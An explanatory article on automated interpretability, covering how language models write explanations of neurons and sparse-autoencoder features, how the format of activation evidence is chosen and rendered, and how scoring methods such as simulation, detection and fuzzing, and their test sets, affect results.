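# How the Format of Activation Evidence Affects LLM-Written Explanations of Model Internals

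## What does a language model see when it is asked to explain a neuron or feature?

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another respond to. A researcher runs a large amount of text through the model under study, notes where one part becomes active, and pastes a few of those passages into a prompt, asking a second model what they have in common. The answer is usually a phrase, such as "names of places or locations". Models have too many parts for people to label by hand, so this phrase is often the only description of a part available.

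The model that writes the explanation has no access to the model being explained and works only from its prompt. Neuronpedia, a public website that collects these explanations, has one for a unit in the small model GPT-2 that begins "There is not enough information provided to determine the behavior of neuron 4". The passages in that prompt apparently contained no activity. The unit is number 1950 on the site, and "neuron 4" presumably refers to its position in the prompt, after three worked examples. A person chose those passages, or wrote the code that chose them, and decided how to mark activity in them. Different choices might well have produced an informative explanation.

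### Tokens, neurons and features

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 splits the name Ocasio-Cortez into seven tokens, judging by an excerpt on Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page. At every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers. Some layers consist of neurons, each of which has one number per token, called its activation. A neuron with a high activation on "metres" and "inches" and zero nearly everywhere else probably relates to lengths.

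Many neurons respond to more than one thing, which makes them harder to label. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One suspected cause is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. This works as long as few concepts appear at once.

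Mixed neurons can reduce a model's loss even without superposition. In a toy example from Bricken and colleagues, a model has a single on/off neuron and sees four equally common patterns, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts the token after A correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires on either A or B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training minimises loss, so it favours the second neuron, which is harder to label.

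The usual way around this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few active features out of many. For an internal state *x* at one token,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b) + b_e\big)_i$$

Here *d_i* is feature *i*'s direction, *f_i(x)* is its activation, and *W_e*, *b* and *b_e* are learned parameters. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a feature's activation is either zero or positive. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of *x* and penalises total activation, which pushes most features to zero at any given token. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 features this way. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that typically fewer than 1% of an SAE's features are active on a given input.

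Most recent work labels features rather than neurons because features are easier to describe. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations of SAE features score significantly higher than explanations of neurons. The labelling procedure is much the same for both.

### From ten million tokens to one sentence

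Delphi, the open-source library that Paulo and colleagues released with their paper, is a convenient pipeline to follow because both its prompts and its code are public. It runs text through the model, records activations, selects excerpts, writes them out, prompts the explainer, and scores the result. The researcher's choices at every step except recording and scoring affect what the explainer sees.

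The first step is to choose a corpus, and that choice limits the evidence available to the explainer. Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens from the RedPajama-v2 dataset, in stretches of 256, through the model being explained, usually called the subject model. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 15% of the features in a layer never activated on this text, so there was nothing to show an explainer. On the Pile, a dataset closer to the training data, the share fell to 1%.

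The software stores the nonzero activations with their tokens and positions. A feature may be active at thousands of places, but the explainer, the language model that writes the description, gets only 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each. That is 1,280 tokens out of ten million, or about one in 7,800. Someone has to choose how many excerpts to take, how long to make them, whether to take the strongest activations or a range of strengths, and whether to include passages where the feature is inactive. In Delphi, these choices are settings. The library's package page, *Automated Interpretability*, describes one component that cuts the excerpts and another that divides them into a set for explaining and a set for scoring.

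Activations are numbers, and a text prompt has no colours or bar charts, so the software next has to write the activity into the text somehow. The result is the rendering. Paulo and colleagues use highlighting, which leaves the text whole and puts delimiters around the active tokens. Shortened excerpts for one of their real features look roughly like this, with the brackets placed by eye:

```
... will <<return>> to about its ...
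... and a <<return>> of responsibility ...
... want to quickly circle <<back>> ...
... were forced to <<retreat>> ...
```

Delphi's full version also lists the activations of the marked tokens after each excerpt.

The excerpts are part of a longer prompt, in which Paulo and colleagues ask the explainer for a short description of what the examples share and tell it not to list alternative readings or mention the brackets. Worked examples come first, including one that uses idioms such as "over the moon" and ends with a sample answer about common idioms and positive sentiment. For the feature above, the explainer answered "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and went on to mention return and reversal. This is broader than necessary, since "going back" would cover all four excerpts. The broader description could still be right, depending on how the feature behaves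 in the rest of the corpus, which the explainer cannot look up.

In the last step, a language model acting as the scorer receives the explanation and some fresh excerpts, and predicts from the explanation alone which excerpts activate the feature. Given five excerpts, it answered yes to "We needed to go back-to", to a mention of the term "regression" and to "game species were driven", and no to a baritone's name and a line about students. One kind of score measures how well such answers match the recorded activations. For the older kind, the scorer predicts an activation for every token. Kim and colleagues point out that when a score is low, the explainer may have missed the pattern, or the SAE may have learned a feature that has no coherent pattern.

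### From GPT-2 to the pipelines of 2026

The method took its present form in May 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the set-up as using 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest single activations, which amounted to 320 of the 3.84 million tokens. It saw them as a token–value list, with one token per line followed by its activation.

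OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Its researchers offered reasons that have shaped later work. A neuron may stand for many concepts at once, which no short phrase can cover. The method also looks only at the text that activates a neuron. These excerpts alone can't show whether a neuron that activates on full stops is preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences.

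Bills and colleagues had already begun to explain directions as well as individual neurons. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), they adjusted directions in layer 10 to fit the explanations better and reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that gain comes from the method itself, since they adjusted the directions to raise the score. SAEs find directions without using explanations, and those directions became the standard object to label after Bricken and colleagues' October 2023 paper.

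The next problem was scaling to many features. In a July 2024 post, EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods. EleutherAI also replaced the token–value list with delimiters. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2* calls Delphi the current standard for labelling SAE features.

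Many people encounter these explanations on Neuronpedia. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) announced the release of the site's code in March 2025, and the site's *Introduction* now lists 8.6 million neurons in 10 models, in addition to SAE features. Neuronpedia offers several explanation methods. One keeps OpenAI's token–value list. Another, *np_max-act-logits*, shows 24 tokens around each activation peak and adds the feature's top ten promoted tokens, the output tokens whose probability the feature raises most. A later variant, *np_acts-logits-general*, provides similar evidence with fewer instructions and is meant for stronger explainers.

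There is no standard format. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) takes its prompts from Delphi and uses Claude Sonnet 5 as both explainer and scorer. It marks tokens above a fixed threshold for each feature, whereas Delphi marks those above 0.3 of the excerpt's maximum, and it gives the explainer one worked example instead of three. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses its own prompt to label features from a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also uses its own prompt, to explain "experts", the blocks that some language models divide their tokens among.

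| Pipeline | Excerpts | How activity appears | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | 5 strongest, 64 tokens each | token–value list | none |
| Paulo and colleagues | 40 from across the activation range, 32 tokens each | delimiters, values listed afterwards | none |
| Neuronpedia, newer method | 24 tokens around each peak | strongest token given separately | 10 promoted tokens, tokens that follow the peak |
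| *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* | 10 strongest tokens, 5 tokens of context on each side | delimiters | 15 tokens with zero activation |
| *The Expert Strikes Back* | strongest snippets, 32 tokens each | double asterisks, up to 5 top tokens listed | 3 promoted tokens |

### What "format" can mean

The rows of that table differ in several ways at once, and people use "format" for all of these differences. It helps to distinguish which evidence is selected, how it is rendered, and what else the prompt contains.

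Selection decides which facts about the feature reach the explainer. One GPT-2 Small feature on Neuronpedia is active on 2.1% of tokens and has the labels "sequential instructions or steps provided in text format" and "phrases that suggest actionable steps or recommendations". Its four strongest excerpts, with activations of 6.08, 5.13, 5.13 and 5.13, all come from the same newsletter sentence about actions "you can take each week", which both labels fit. The fifth excerpt, at 4.40, is about a stimulus making things worse. Still weaker excerpts include one about insurers who drop benefits, a dollar sign in a financial report and, at 0.83, a fragment of the word "Intrinsic". Neither label describes these. An explainer shown only the top four excerpts would have had to generalise from one sentence. Including excerpts with no activity or lists of promoted tokens also counts as selection, because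 they add facts.

Rendering is how the chosen evidence appears on the page. It includes whether the evidence is a list or running text, whether tokens are marked with brackets or asterisks, whether activation values are shown, and whether line breaks are kept. It also includes the threshold for marking a token, because changing the threshold changes which words are marked but not the excerpt itself. Lee and colleagues ran a clean test of rendering by comparing OpenAI's token–value list with four other layouts on the same neurons, rewriting the same worked examples to match each layout.

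The rest of the prompt can also change a label, even when the evidence stays the same. It includes the instructions, worked examples, any request to reason step by step, and any limit on length. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a feature that Neuronpedia's older method explained in 23 words and its newer method explained as "sounds". Lin had told the explainer to be concise and given it examples of padding to avoid, so at least the brevity has little to do with the evidence.

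That newer method also shows why it helps to vary one thing at a time. For another feature, the older prompt produced "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as explainer. The newer one produced "say 8", which is correct because an 8 always follows the strongest token. But the newer prompt had added promoted tokens, a separate list of the tokens that follow each peak, and a demand for brevity all at once. Lin can still infer that the list of following tokens probably helped, because the promoted tokens had nothing to do with the number 8. He credits the promoted tokens with changing a third feature's explanation from a muddle of locations, politics and code to "cities". An average improvement over thousands of features would be harder to attribute to particular changes.

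A comparison of formats also has to keep the explainer model fixed. GPT-4o produced the label "names of places or locations" for a feature of Gemma 2B, using OpenAI's token–value list. Neuronpedia records that GPT-4o mini, using the same method on the same feature, wrote of "economic agreements or negotiations".

Drawing a new sample of excerpts under the same rule can affect a score more than the thing a researcher wants to measure. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) separately varied the corpus, the random draw of excerpts, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. On the small model Pythia-160M, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in one common score, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. If two renderings are tested on different draws, their scores could easily differ by chance, so both prompts need exactly the same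 excerpts.

Keeping them the same takes some discipline, because the choices affect one another. By Lee and colleagues' count, a token–value list takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text. Switching to highlighting therefore frees most of the prompt, and it is natural to fill the space with more excerpts. Doing so changes the selection as well as the rendering, so if the score goes up, either change could be the reason.

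## How is an explanation scored, and how do the test examples change the score?

Researchers usually judge a change of format by the scores of the explanations it produces. Those scores also depend on how researchers ask the scorer to predict a feature's activity and how they pick the test excerpts. Together, these choices can move the same explanation from a perfect score to chance level.

### Simulation

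Simulation is the older kind of score, from Bills and colleagues' work on GPT-2 XL, in which the scorer predicts an activation for every token. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between these predictions and the recorded activations:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

Here *a_t* is the recorded activation at token *t*, *s_t* is the predicted activation, and the bars mark averages over all test tokens. Perfect predictions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive constant doesn't change the score, so if the true activations are 0, 3 and 6, predictions of 0, 1 and 2 still score 1. To score well, the scorer has to find the active tokens and predict their relative strengths.

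SAE features are zero on nearly all tokens, so predicting their activations is mostly a matter of finding the active tokens. Paulo and colleagues point out that a predictor could capture most of the variance by guessing the average nonzero activation wherever it expects activity, and zero elsewhere. Simulation is therefore an expensive way to answer something close to a yes-or-no question. They estimate that simulating 100 test excerpts takes about 105,000 input tokens in the cheaper form and 497,000 in the form that works with closed models. With Llama 3.1 70B as scorer, that costs $3,600 or $18,700 per 100,000 features, compared with $588 for the simplest yes-or-no score.

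Simulation also penalizes overly broad explanations too little. EleutherAI calls this a bias toward recall, which is the share of a feature's activity that an explanation covers. Precision is the share of the text fitting the explanation that activates the feature. On an English corpus, the explanation "English text" would have perfect recall but very low precision for almost any feature.

### Yes-or-no scores

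Paulo and colleagues treat an explanation as a classifier that should separate active excerpts from inactive ones. In detection, the scorer sees five unmarked excerpts at a time, in shuffled order, and labels each one 1 (active) or 0 (inactive). The detection score is the share of correct labels. The scorer only has to judge whether an excerpt is the kind of text the explanation describes, not which token the feature responds to.

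This still leaves room for interpretation. One worked example in the detection prompt uses an explanation about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". The answer given marks an excerpt about a tight end and another about tackles and guards as matches, but not one about a defensive end. It would be hard to get all three right from the explanation alone.

Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. The scorer sees excerpts with some tokens between delimiters and judges whether every marked token fits the explanation. For the football explanation, it should accept an excerpt with "running backs" and "end" marked, and reject one with "about" and "men" marked. EleutherAI's original method made the incorrect examples by marking random inactive tokens in active excerpts. The number marked matched the average number of active tokens per excerpt. Because the scorer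 is shown which tokens to judge, fuzzing mostly tests whether the explanation names the right tokens, and an explanation that is vague about context can still score well.

The other two scores use no written answers. For embedding scoring, a small model of 400 million parameters turns the explanation and each excerpt into vectors, and the excerpts most similar to the explanation count as predicted active. For surprisal scoring, a base language model measures how much more probable an excerpt *x* becomes when the explanation *z* precedes it:

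$$\log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde{z})$$

The stand-in explanation *z̃* is always "Various unrelated sentences". Both methods report an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen active excerpt ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one. Embedding scoring costs only about $50 per 100,000 features, but it depends on general similarity of meaning, which is a poor guide to a feature that responds to one common word. Surprisal scoring favours explanations that make the whole excerpt easier to predict, even though the feature may depend on a small part of it. (Paulo and colleagues also have an intervention score, for features that are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output.)

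| Score | What the scorer does | Median for a random explanation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | judges whether marked tokens fit | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | predicts an activation for every token | −0.02 | 0.60 |
| Detection | picks out active excerpts | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | measures how predictable the excerpt becomes | – | 0.34 |
| Embedding | compares the meaning of explanation and excerpt | 0.51 | 0.32 |

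### What counts as a good score?

The human ratings in the last column cover 81 explanations and 700 excerpts. People rated how well an explanation fitted an excerpt on a four-point scale from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". Fuzzing scored highest, but with only 81 explanations, its lead of 0.69 to 0.59 could easily be due to chance. The wording of the top rating may also have favoured fuzzing, since it mentions tokens. The much lower figures for surprisal and embedding are less likely to be due to chance.

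As a baseline, Paulo and colleagues gave features explanations that belonged to other features. The median fuzzing and detection scores were both 0.51, about what guessing would achieve. Explanations of features from an SAE with random weights scored slightly better, at 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, presumably because even a random direction responds to some tokens more than others.

Explanations of trained features had median scores of 0.76 and 0.74. Human-written explanations for a smaller set of 100 features had medians of 0.75 and 0.74. A human explanation therefore scores only about 0.24 higher than a useless one. A 0.02 difference between formats is about a twelfth of that range, and a fuzzing score of 0.6 is much closer to a useless explanation's score than it appears.

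The score also depends on the scorer model. For the same explanations, Llama 3.1 8B gave median scores of 0.70 for both fuzzing and detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 from the 70B version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fuzzing and detection scores were similar to the 70B model's, but its median simulation score was higher (0.33 versus 0.29). A weaker scorer makes explanations look worse, so scores from different scorers aren't comparable.

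### One explanation, two scores

Across 800 explanations, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation and 0.73 between fuzzing and detection, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. They then looked at individual features where the scores disagreed.

One feature of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Its explanation was "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", with a remark that the tone is often formal or descriptive. The feature was active mainly on "is", in sentences such as "this is technically correct syntax". In the fuzzing test, the scorer identified "is" between delimiters as a linking verb and correctly answered yes, and it could answer no just as easily when the delimiters were around a random word.

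The detection test had no delimiters. Nearly every English passage has a verb that links a subject to something, so the scorer could rely only on the remark about tone. It did worse than guessing, rejecting the real examples and accepting inactive ones, including a sentence in which a neuroscientist "calls the research a technologic tour de force". The explanation identifies the right tokens but gives almost no useful information about when they activate the feature.

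The URL feature failed differently. Its explanation, which described URLs that contain query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. In the fuzzing test, the marked text was either part of a link or obviously something else, so it was easy for the scorer to judge. In simulation, the scorer had to decide which parts of each URL were active, and the explanation didn't specify them. Whether this is a serious fault depends on the explanation's purpose, since it does tell readers what sort of text the feature responds to.

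Two more cases show what embedding scoring measures. A feature that fired on the word "plus" had an explanation about logical operators and conjunctions, which scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding. The simulator could find the "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, but the sentence as a whole doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions. An explanation about words for movement and progression scored 0.74 on embedding, since most of the active excerpts mentioned motion, but 0.04 on simulation, since the simulator identified the wrong words within them.

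None of the yes-or-no scores measure whether an explanation correctly describes how strongly a feature activates. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) tested this with 80 artificial features whose correct explanations were fixed in advance. Each feature was strongly active in some scenes, moderately active in others and inactive in the rest. The scorers compared the correct explanation with a rival that swapped the strong and moderate scenes, so both implied the same yes-or-no answers. At telling the two apart, a graded score called DAME beat binary detection by 0.42 and an adapted form of fuzzing by 0.76, with credit for ties.

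The experiment was designed around this weakness, so the gaps don't measure how often real explanations differ only in how they describe activation strength. But the gaps do matter for formats that show activation values. If an explainer uses those values to write "strongest on legal contracts, weaker on other formal documents", detection and fuzzing scores cannot reflect the extra information.

### The word "stop"

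The choice of excerpts can matter as much as the choice of score. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". An explainer that misses this condition might write "the word stop".

Suppose a detection test has ten active excerpts and ten random inactive ones. All the active excerpts contain "stop", so the scorer labels them active. The random excerpts are about topics such as football and mortgages, and none happens to contain the word, so the scorer labels them inactive and the explanation gets 20 out of 20.

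If we keep the same feature and explanation but replace the random excerpts with ten that contain "stop" in other settings, such as "the bus stop" or "they had to stop for petrol", the scorer marks all 20 excerpts as active and gets ten right. The new excerpts are hard negatives, which are inactive excerpts that closely resemble the active ones. The explanation now scores 0.5, the same as a random explanation would.

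An explanation can also be too narrow. If five of the active excerpts have "don't stop" and five have "won't stop", then the explanation "stop after don't" misses the five with "won't stop" and gets everything else right.

| Explanation | Tested with random inactive excerpts | Tested with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "the word stop" | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| "stop after don't" | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "stop after don't or won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

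The broad explanation beats the narrow one and ties with the correct one when the test uses random excerpts, but it scores lowest with hard negatives. A researcher testing whether longer excerpts help an explainer notice the "don't" could therefore score explanations on random excerpts for thousands of features like this one and find no benefit, even if every explanation had improved from the broad version to the correct one.

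Simulation scoring reduces the penalty. Suppose all 20 excerpts are 32 tokens long, each contains one "stop", and the feature has the same activation whenever it fires. A simulator that marks every "stop" finds all ten active tokens and adds ten false ones, out of 640 tokens. The correlation is still 0.70, because the simulator gets credit for the 620 other tokens that it leaves at zero. EleutherAI described this leniency.

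Fuzzing might not detect the mistake. If the wrongly marked examples are active excerpts with random words marked, the scorer accepts "stop", rejects everything else and gets a perfect score. To catch the error, the test would need inactive excerpts with "stop" marked.

### The 2023 audit of GPT-4's explanations

Real explanations had this problem from the start. Huang, Geiger and colleagues audited the highest-scoring explanations from Bills and colleagues' project in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8.

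For each explanation, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The neuron should have been active on them if the explanation was right. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fitted the explanation. The generated sentences help detect explanations that are too broad, while the corpus text helps detect those that leave things out.

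Precision was 0.64, meaning that the neuron did not activate on 36% of the test sentences that should have activated it. Recall was 0.50, so the explanations covered only half of the activity in the test sentences. The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. Randomly paired explanations scored 0.00, so the explanations did contain real information, but they were much less accurate than one would expect from scores above 0.8.

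The individual errors are often strange. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled as responding to colours, was active on "violet" and "pink" but not "magenta".

Part of this evaluation is harsh on the explanations. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues had said that a high score meant the explanation accounted for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. Low recall could therefore partly reflect weak activations that nobody had tried to explain. The low precision is harder to explain this way, because a neuron that does not activate on "Thursday" is not a days-of-the-week detector at any threshold.

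The audit also found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the original simulation score. This suggests that simulation scores couldn't rank the best explanations, but it doesn't show that they are useless in general, because all 300 explanations came from the narrow range above 0.8. In a separate test, the researchers changed neurons' activations and found little or no causal effect on the model's output.

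The original scores were high because of the test set. Bills and colleagues scored each neuron on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and has the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts. If a fraction *p* of excerpts contain it, the chance is

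$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

Even if one excerpt in a hundred mentioned 2001, which is generous, the explanation would escape detection 95% of the time.

A larger random sample doesn't help much, because few random excerpts are of the kind that exposes the mistake. About one in 100 random inactive excerpts would contain "2001", so a sample of 100 would probably reveal it. But in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, that would be one wrong answer out of 200, and the score would only fall from 1.00 to 0.995.

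### Test sets since then

Yes-or-no scoring made larger test sets practical, and researchers used them mainly to test explanations across more of a feature's activation range. Paulo and colleagues test each explanation on 100 active excerpts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 inactive ones. An explanation that fits only the strongest examples loses points on the weaker ones, but it could still score well if all the active excerpts were top-activating examples.

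Other test sets are smaller and less even. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025), a widely used set of SAE evaluations, uses 14 excerpts per feature. Ten are random, two have the highest activations, and two are sampled in a way that favours higher activations. GPT-4o mini predicts which excerpts activate the feature, and the score is the share of its predictions that are correct.

A sparse feature is nearly always inactive on all ten random excerpts. When it is, a scorer that answers "inactive" every time gets 10 out of 14, or 0.71. On a balanced test set it would get 0.50. A bad explanation often leads the scorer to do this. If a feature responds to cooking terms but its explanation is "Roman numerals", the scorer will answer "inactive" for almost every excerpt. A score of 0.71, which is respectable by Paulo and colleagues' standards, can therefore come from a useless explanation here.

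Partial failures also look better than they should. An explanation that recognises two of the four active excerpts and correctly rejects the rest scores 12 out of 14, or 0.86, despite missing half of the feature's activity. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this by averaging the success rates on active and inactive excerpts:

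$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active excerpts accepted}}{\text{all active excerpts}} + \frac{\text{inactive excerpts rejected}}{\text{all inactive excerpts}}\right)$$

On the 14 SAEBench excerpts, this formula would give 0.75 to the explanation that misses half the activity, and 0.50 to one that leads the scorer to reject everything. Kurochkin and colleagues also use equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts, up to 64 of each, but they take the active ones from above the feature's median activation, so their test provides little evidence about weak activity.

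*C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) prints a complete set of 15 test excerpts, which shows how easy the task can be. The explanation is about words for round or circular shapes. Six excerpts contain "round" or "circular", and the other nine include a list of countries, a headline about Facebook and a complaint about traders' mindsets. The only excerpt that requires any thought is about the "eleventh round" of a sports series. It isn't surprising that the average scores for different SAE designs are high, ranging from 0.88 to 0.92.

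Jin and colleagues also compared GPT-5 mini's answers with those of three people on 30 features, and 97.3% of the individual predictions matched. The resulting feature scores had an average correlation of 0.74. This is good evidence that the model reads explanations much as people do. But people can also easily tell a circular bezel from a list of countries, so the agreement isn't evidence that the test can detect an explanation that is slightly too broad.

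Small test sets also make scores noisy. For an explanation with a true accuracy of 0.75, the standard error of the measured score is about 0.12 with 14 excerpts, 0.10 with 20 and 0.03 with 200. Van der Ben and colleagues used ten top-activating and ten random inactive excerpts, and measured the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. This share, the intraclass correlation, would be 1 if each feature's score stayed the same whenever they repeated the test.

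With newly drawn excerpts, the share was close to zero for simulation on both models tested, 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, and 0.35 and 0.16 for fuzzing. The ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped reliably with the ten highest on another only under fuzzing. Average scores changed much less between draws, so comparisons of formats over hundreds of features should be less affected.

Van der Ben and colleagues also reworded the explanations without changing their meaning. Simulation and detection held up well, with shares between 0.82 and 0.93, but the shares for fuzzing were only 0.24 and 0.27, and they advise against relying on fuzzing alone. Yet fuzzing ranked first in Paulo and colleagues' human ratings. The larger test sets in that work may explain part of the difference. A new prompt format nearly always changes the wording of explanations, so a small gain in fuzzing scores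 could come from phrasing rather than from a better understanding of the feature.

### Harder tests

Nearly all of these test sets still choose their inactive excerpts at random, so they share the weakness that Huang and colleagues identified. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text and that a random inactive excerpt is unlikely to contain the token in question. The test therefore can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a certain context.

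One remedy is to use the SAE itself to find hard negatives. Large SAEs often split a concept among several features with similar directions, so text that activates a feature's neighbour but not the feature itself should make a good hard negative. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 but reported the results only in an appendix, because its method didn't fully account for features that are active together. Paulo and colleagues cite work in which a significant fraction of explanations were too imprecise to distinguish a feature from its close neighbours.

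Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, score explanations in two separate tests. The first compares up to 50 active excerpts with 50 random inactive ones. The second compares the same active excerpts with up to 50 inactive ones on which a neighbour, another feature with a similar direction, is active.

| Test set | Active excerpts | Inactive excerpts | Score for always answering "inactive" |
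|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, 2024 | 50, from across the range | 20 random | 0.50 (balanced accuracy) |
| Paulo and colleagues | 100, from across the range | 100 random | 0.50 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | 2 strongest, 2 weighted towards strong | 10 random | 0.71 |
| Kurochkin and colleagues | up to 64, above the median | up to 64 random | 0.50 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | 10 strongest | 10 random | 0.50 |
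| Delisle and Tan | up to 50 | 50 random; separately, up to 50 hard negatives | 0.50 |

It is sensible to keep the two results separate, because a score on hard negatives has no natural scale. In the "stop" example, the broad explanation scores 0.5 whether half of all occurrences of "stop" follow "don't" or "won't" or only one in fifty does. The explanation's precision in ordinary text would be 50% in the first case and 2% in the second. Researchers can also make hard negatives as hard as they like, so scores from two papers are comparable only if the excerpts were chosen in the same way.

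Fuzzing has also needed fixes. In its 2024 post, EleutherAI reported that the scorer "utterly fails" to recognise wrongly marked excerpts, even though the marks were on random tokens. Kurochkin and colleagues use a different mixture, in which half the excerpts are active and correctly marked, a quarter are active and wrongly marked, and a quarter are inactive with random marks. This tests a wider range of mistakes, but random marks will still rarely fall on an inactive "stop".

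The alternative is to build the test from the explanation, as Huang and colleagues did. EleutherAI asked a language model to write ten examples that should activate a feature according to its explanation, then ran them through the subject model. For a significant fraction of 300 explanations, the examples failed to activate the feature. Some of those failures may have been due to the model that wrote the examples rather than the explanation. The method also misses explanations that are too narrow. Given the explanation "stop after don't", a model will write only sentences with "don't", which will all activate the feature even if it also activates elsewhere.

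The choice of test examples can decide whether a broad explanation passes. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Text written to fit that label produced no activation. The paper's explainer narrowed the description to the programming language Dart and named specific objects in Dart code, and text written from that description activated the feature strongly. Another feature was labelled as third-person singular verbs, but text written to fit that label also produced no activation. The feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. These are hand-picked successes, but both original labels might well have passed a detection test that used random inactive excerpts, since Dart is used to build web pages and "Hates" is a third-person singular verb.

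## Is it better to highlight tokens, list activation values, or do both?

On these scores, highlighting has usually done better than the token–value list or about as well. Adding activation values to the highlighting has made very little measurable difference. However, most of the evidence comes from two studies, and their explainers date from 2024 or earlier.

### One excerpt in four renderings

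One of Delphi's worked examples contains the excerpt "and he was over the moon to find", with activations of 5 on "over", 6 on "the" and 9 on "moon". If the other tokens are at zero, the token–value list looks like this:

```
and     0
he      0
was     0
over    5
the     6
moon    9
to      0
find    0
```

Highlighting keeps the sentence in one piece and leaves out the numbers:

```
and he was <<over the moon>> to find
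```

A researcher can also leave the text unmarked and list the active tokens after it:

```
and he was over the moon to find
Active tokens: over, the, moon
```

Highlighting plus values, which Paulo and colleagues use, has both delimiters and numbers:

```
and he was <<over the moon>> to find
Values: over 5, the 6, moon 9
```

The token–value list contains the most information, but the explainer has to reassemble the sentence from a column of tokens. Highlighting shows where the feature was active, but not that its activation on "moon" was nearly twice that on "over". With text plus a token list, the explainer gets an ordinary sentence but can't always tell which occurrence of a word was active. If this excerpt went on to mention "the keys", the list wouldn't show which "the" was active.

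Separate lists can also be hard to match up. In a reasoning trace on Neuronpedia, an explainer gets a list of a feature's strongest tokens, including "to" and "Sho", and a list of the tokens that followed them, including "study" and "oting". The lists seem to be in the same order, so "to" should go with "study". The explainer correctly pairs "Sho" with "oting", but it also pairs "to" with a colon and with "oting".

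*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) puts the values inline, in brackets after each highly active token, so the phrase would read roughly "over [5] the [6] moon [9]". The brackets interrupt the text only at those tokens. However, the prompt is for a judge that chooses between two finished descriptions, not for an explainer.

### Turning activations into digits and marks

Neurons and features peak at very different activations, so a raw value of 5 may be high for one and low for another. Pipelines that show values therefore usually convert them to whole numbers from 0 to 10. A simple version of the rule is

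$$v_t = \mathrm{round}\left(10 \times \frac{\max(a_t, 0)}{a_{\max}}\right)$$

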